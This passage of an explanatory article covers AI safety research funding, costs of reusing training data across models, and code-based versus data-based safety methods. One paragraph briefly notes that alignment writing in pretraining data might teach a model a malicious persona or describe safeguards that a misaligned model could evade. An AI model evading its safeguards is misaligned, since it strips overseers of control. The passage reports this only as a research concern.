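OpenAI also gave $7.5 million in February 2026 to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that independent researchers often struggle to do work that requires frontier models and large amounts of computing power. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an older post, urged labs to offer access to activations as well as fine-tuning and log-probabilities. None of the hosted services described here lets a researcher train on the activations of a closed model.

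### Data has transfer costs too

Developers can easily use text from one another's models. Axios reports that in the last phase of training Inkling, Thinking Machines used data generated by other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. But a dataset that suits one model can harm another. Training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers harmed Gemini when Irpan and colleagues tried it.

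A dataset can also conflict with the rest of the training data. Suppose a safety dataset has 2,000 refusals of questions about drug doses, and a medical dataset has 6,000 answers to similar questions. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups, the model gets the lowest loss by refusing 25% of the time, which neither team wanted. Other conflicts are harder to predict. Shah told 80,000 Hours that adding a dataset to post-training sometimes makes a model worse at something completely unrelated, and the company then can't use the dataset.

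Ideas about what makes good training data also change. Shah told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, people had favoured adding alignment research to pretraining text so that models could help with such research. By late 2025, opinion had almost reversed, and researchers preferred to filter it out. The text might teach a model to adopt the persona of a malicious AI, or describe safeguards that a misaligned model could then evade. A company that had already trained on it would have to pretrain again or rely on unlearning, because deleting the files wouldn't undo the effect on the model.

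Code can sometimes stay useful for longer than data. The same program can find a steering direction in each new model, while responses written for an old model may need rewriting. Suppose an internals-based method takes eight weeks to install and one week to retune for each model, while a dataset takes one week to install and two weeks to refresh and check for each model. For n models, the totals are 8 + n weeks and 1 + 2n weeks, so the internals-based method takes less total time after the seventh model. If a new architecture forces the developer to install the code a second time, it takes less total time only after the fifteenth.
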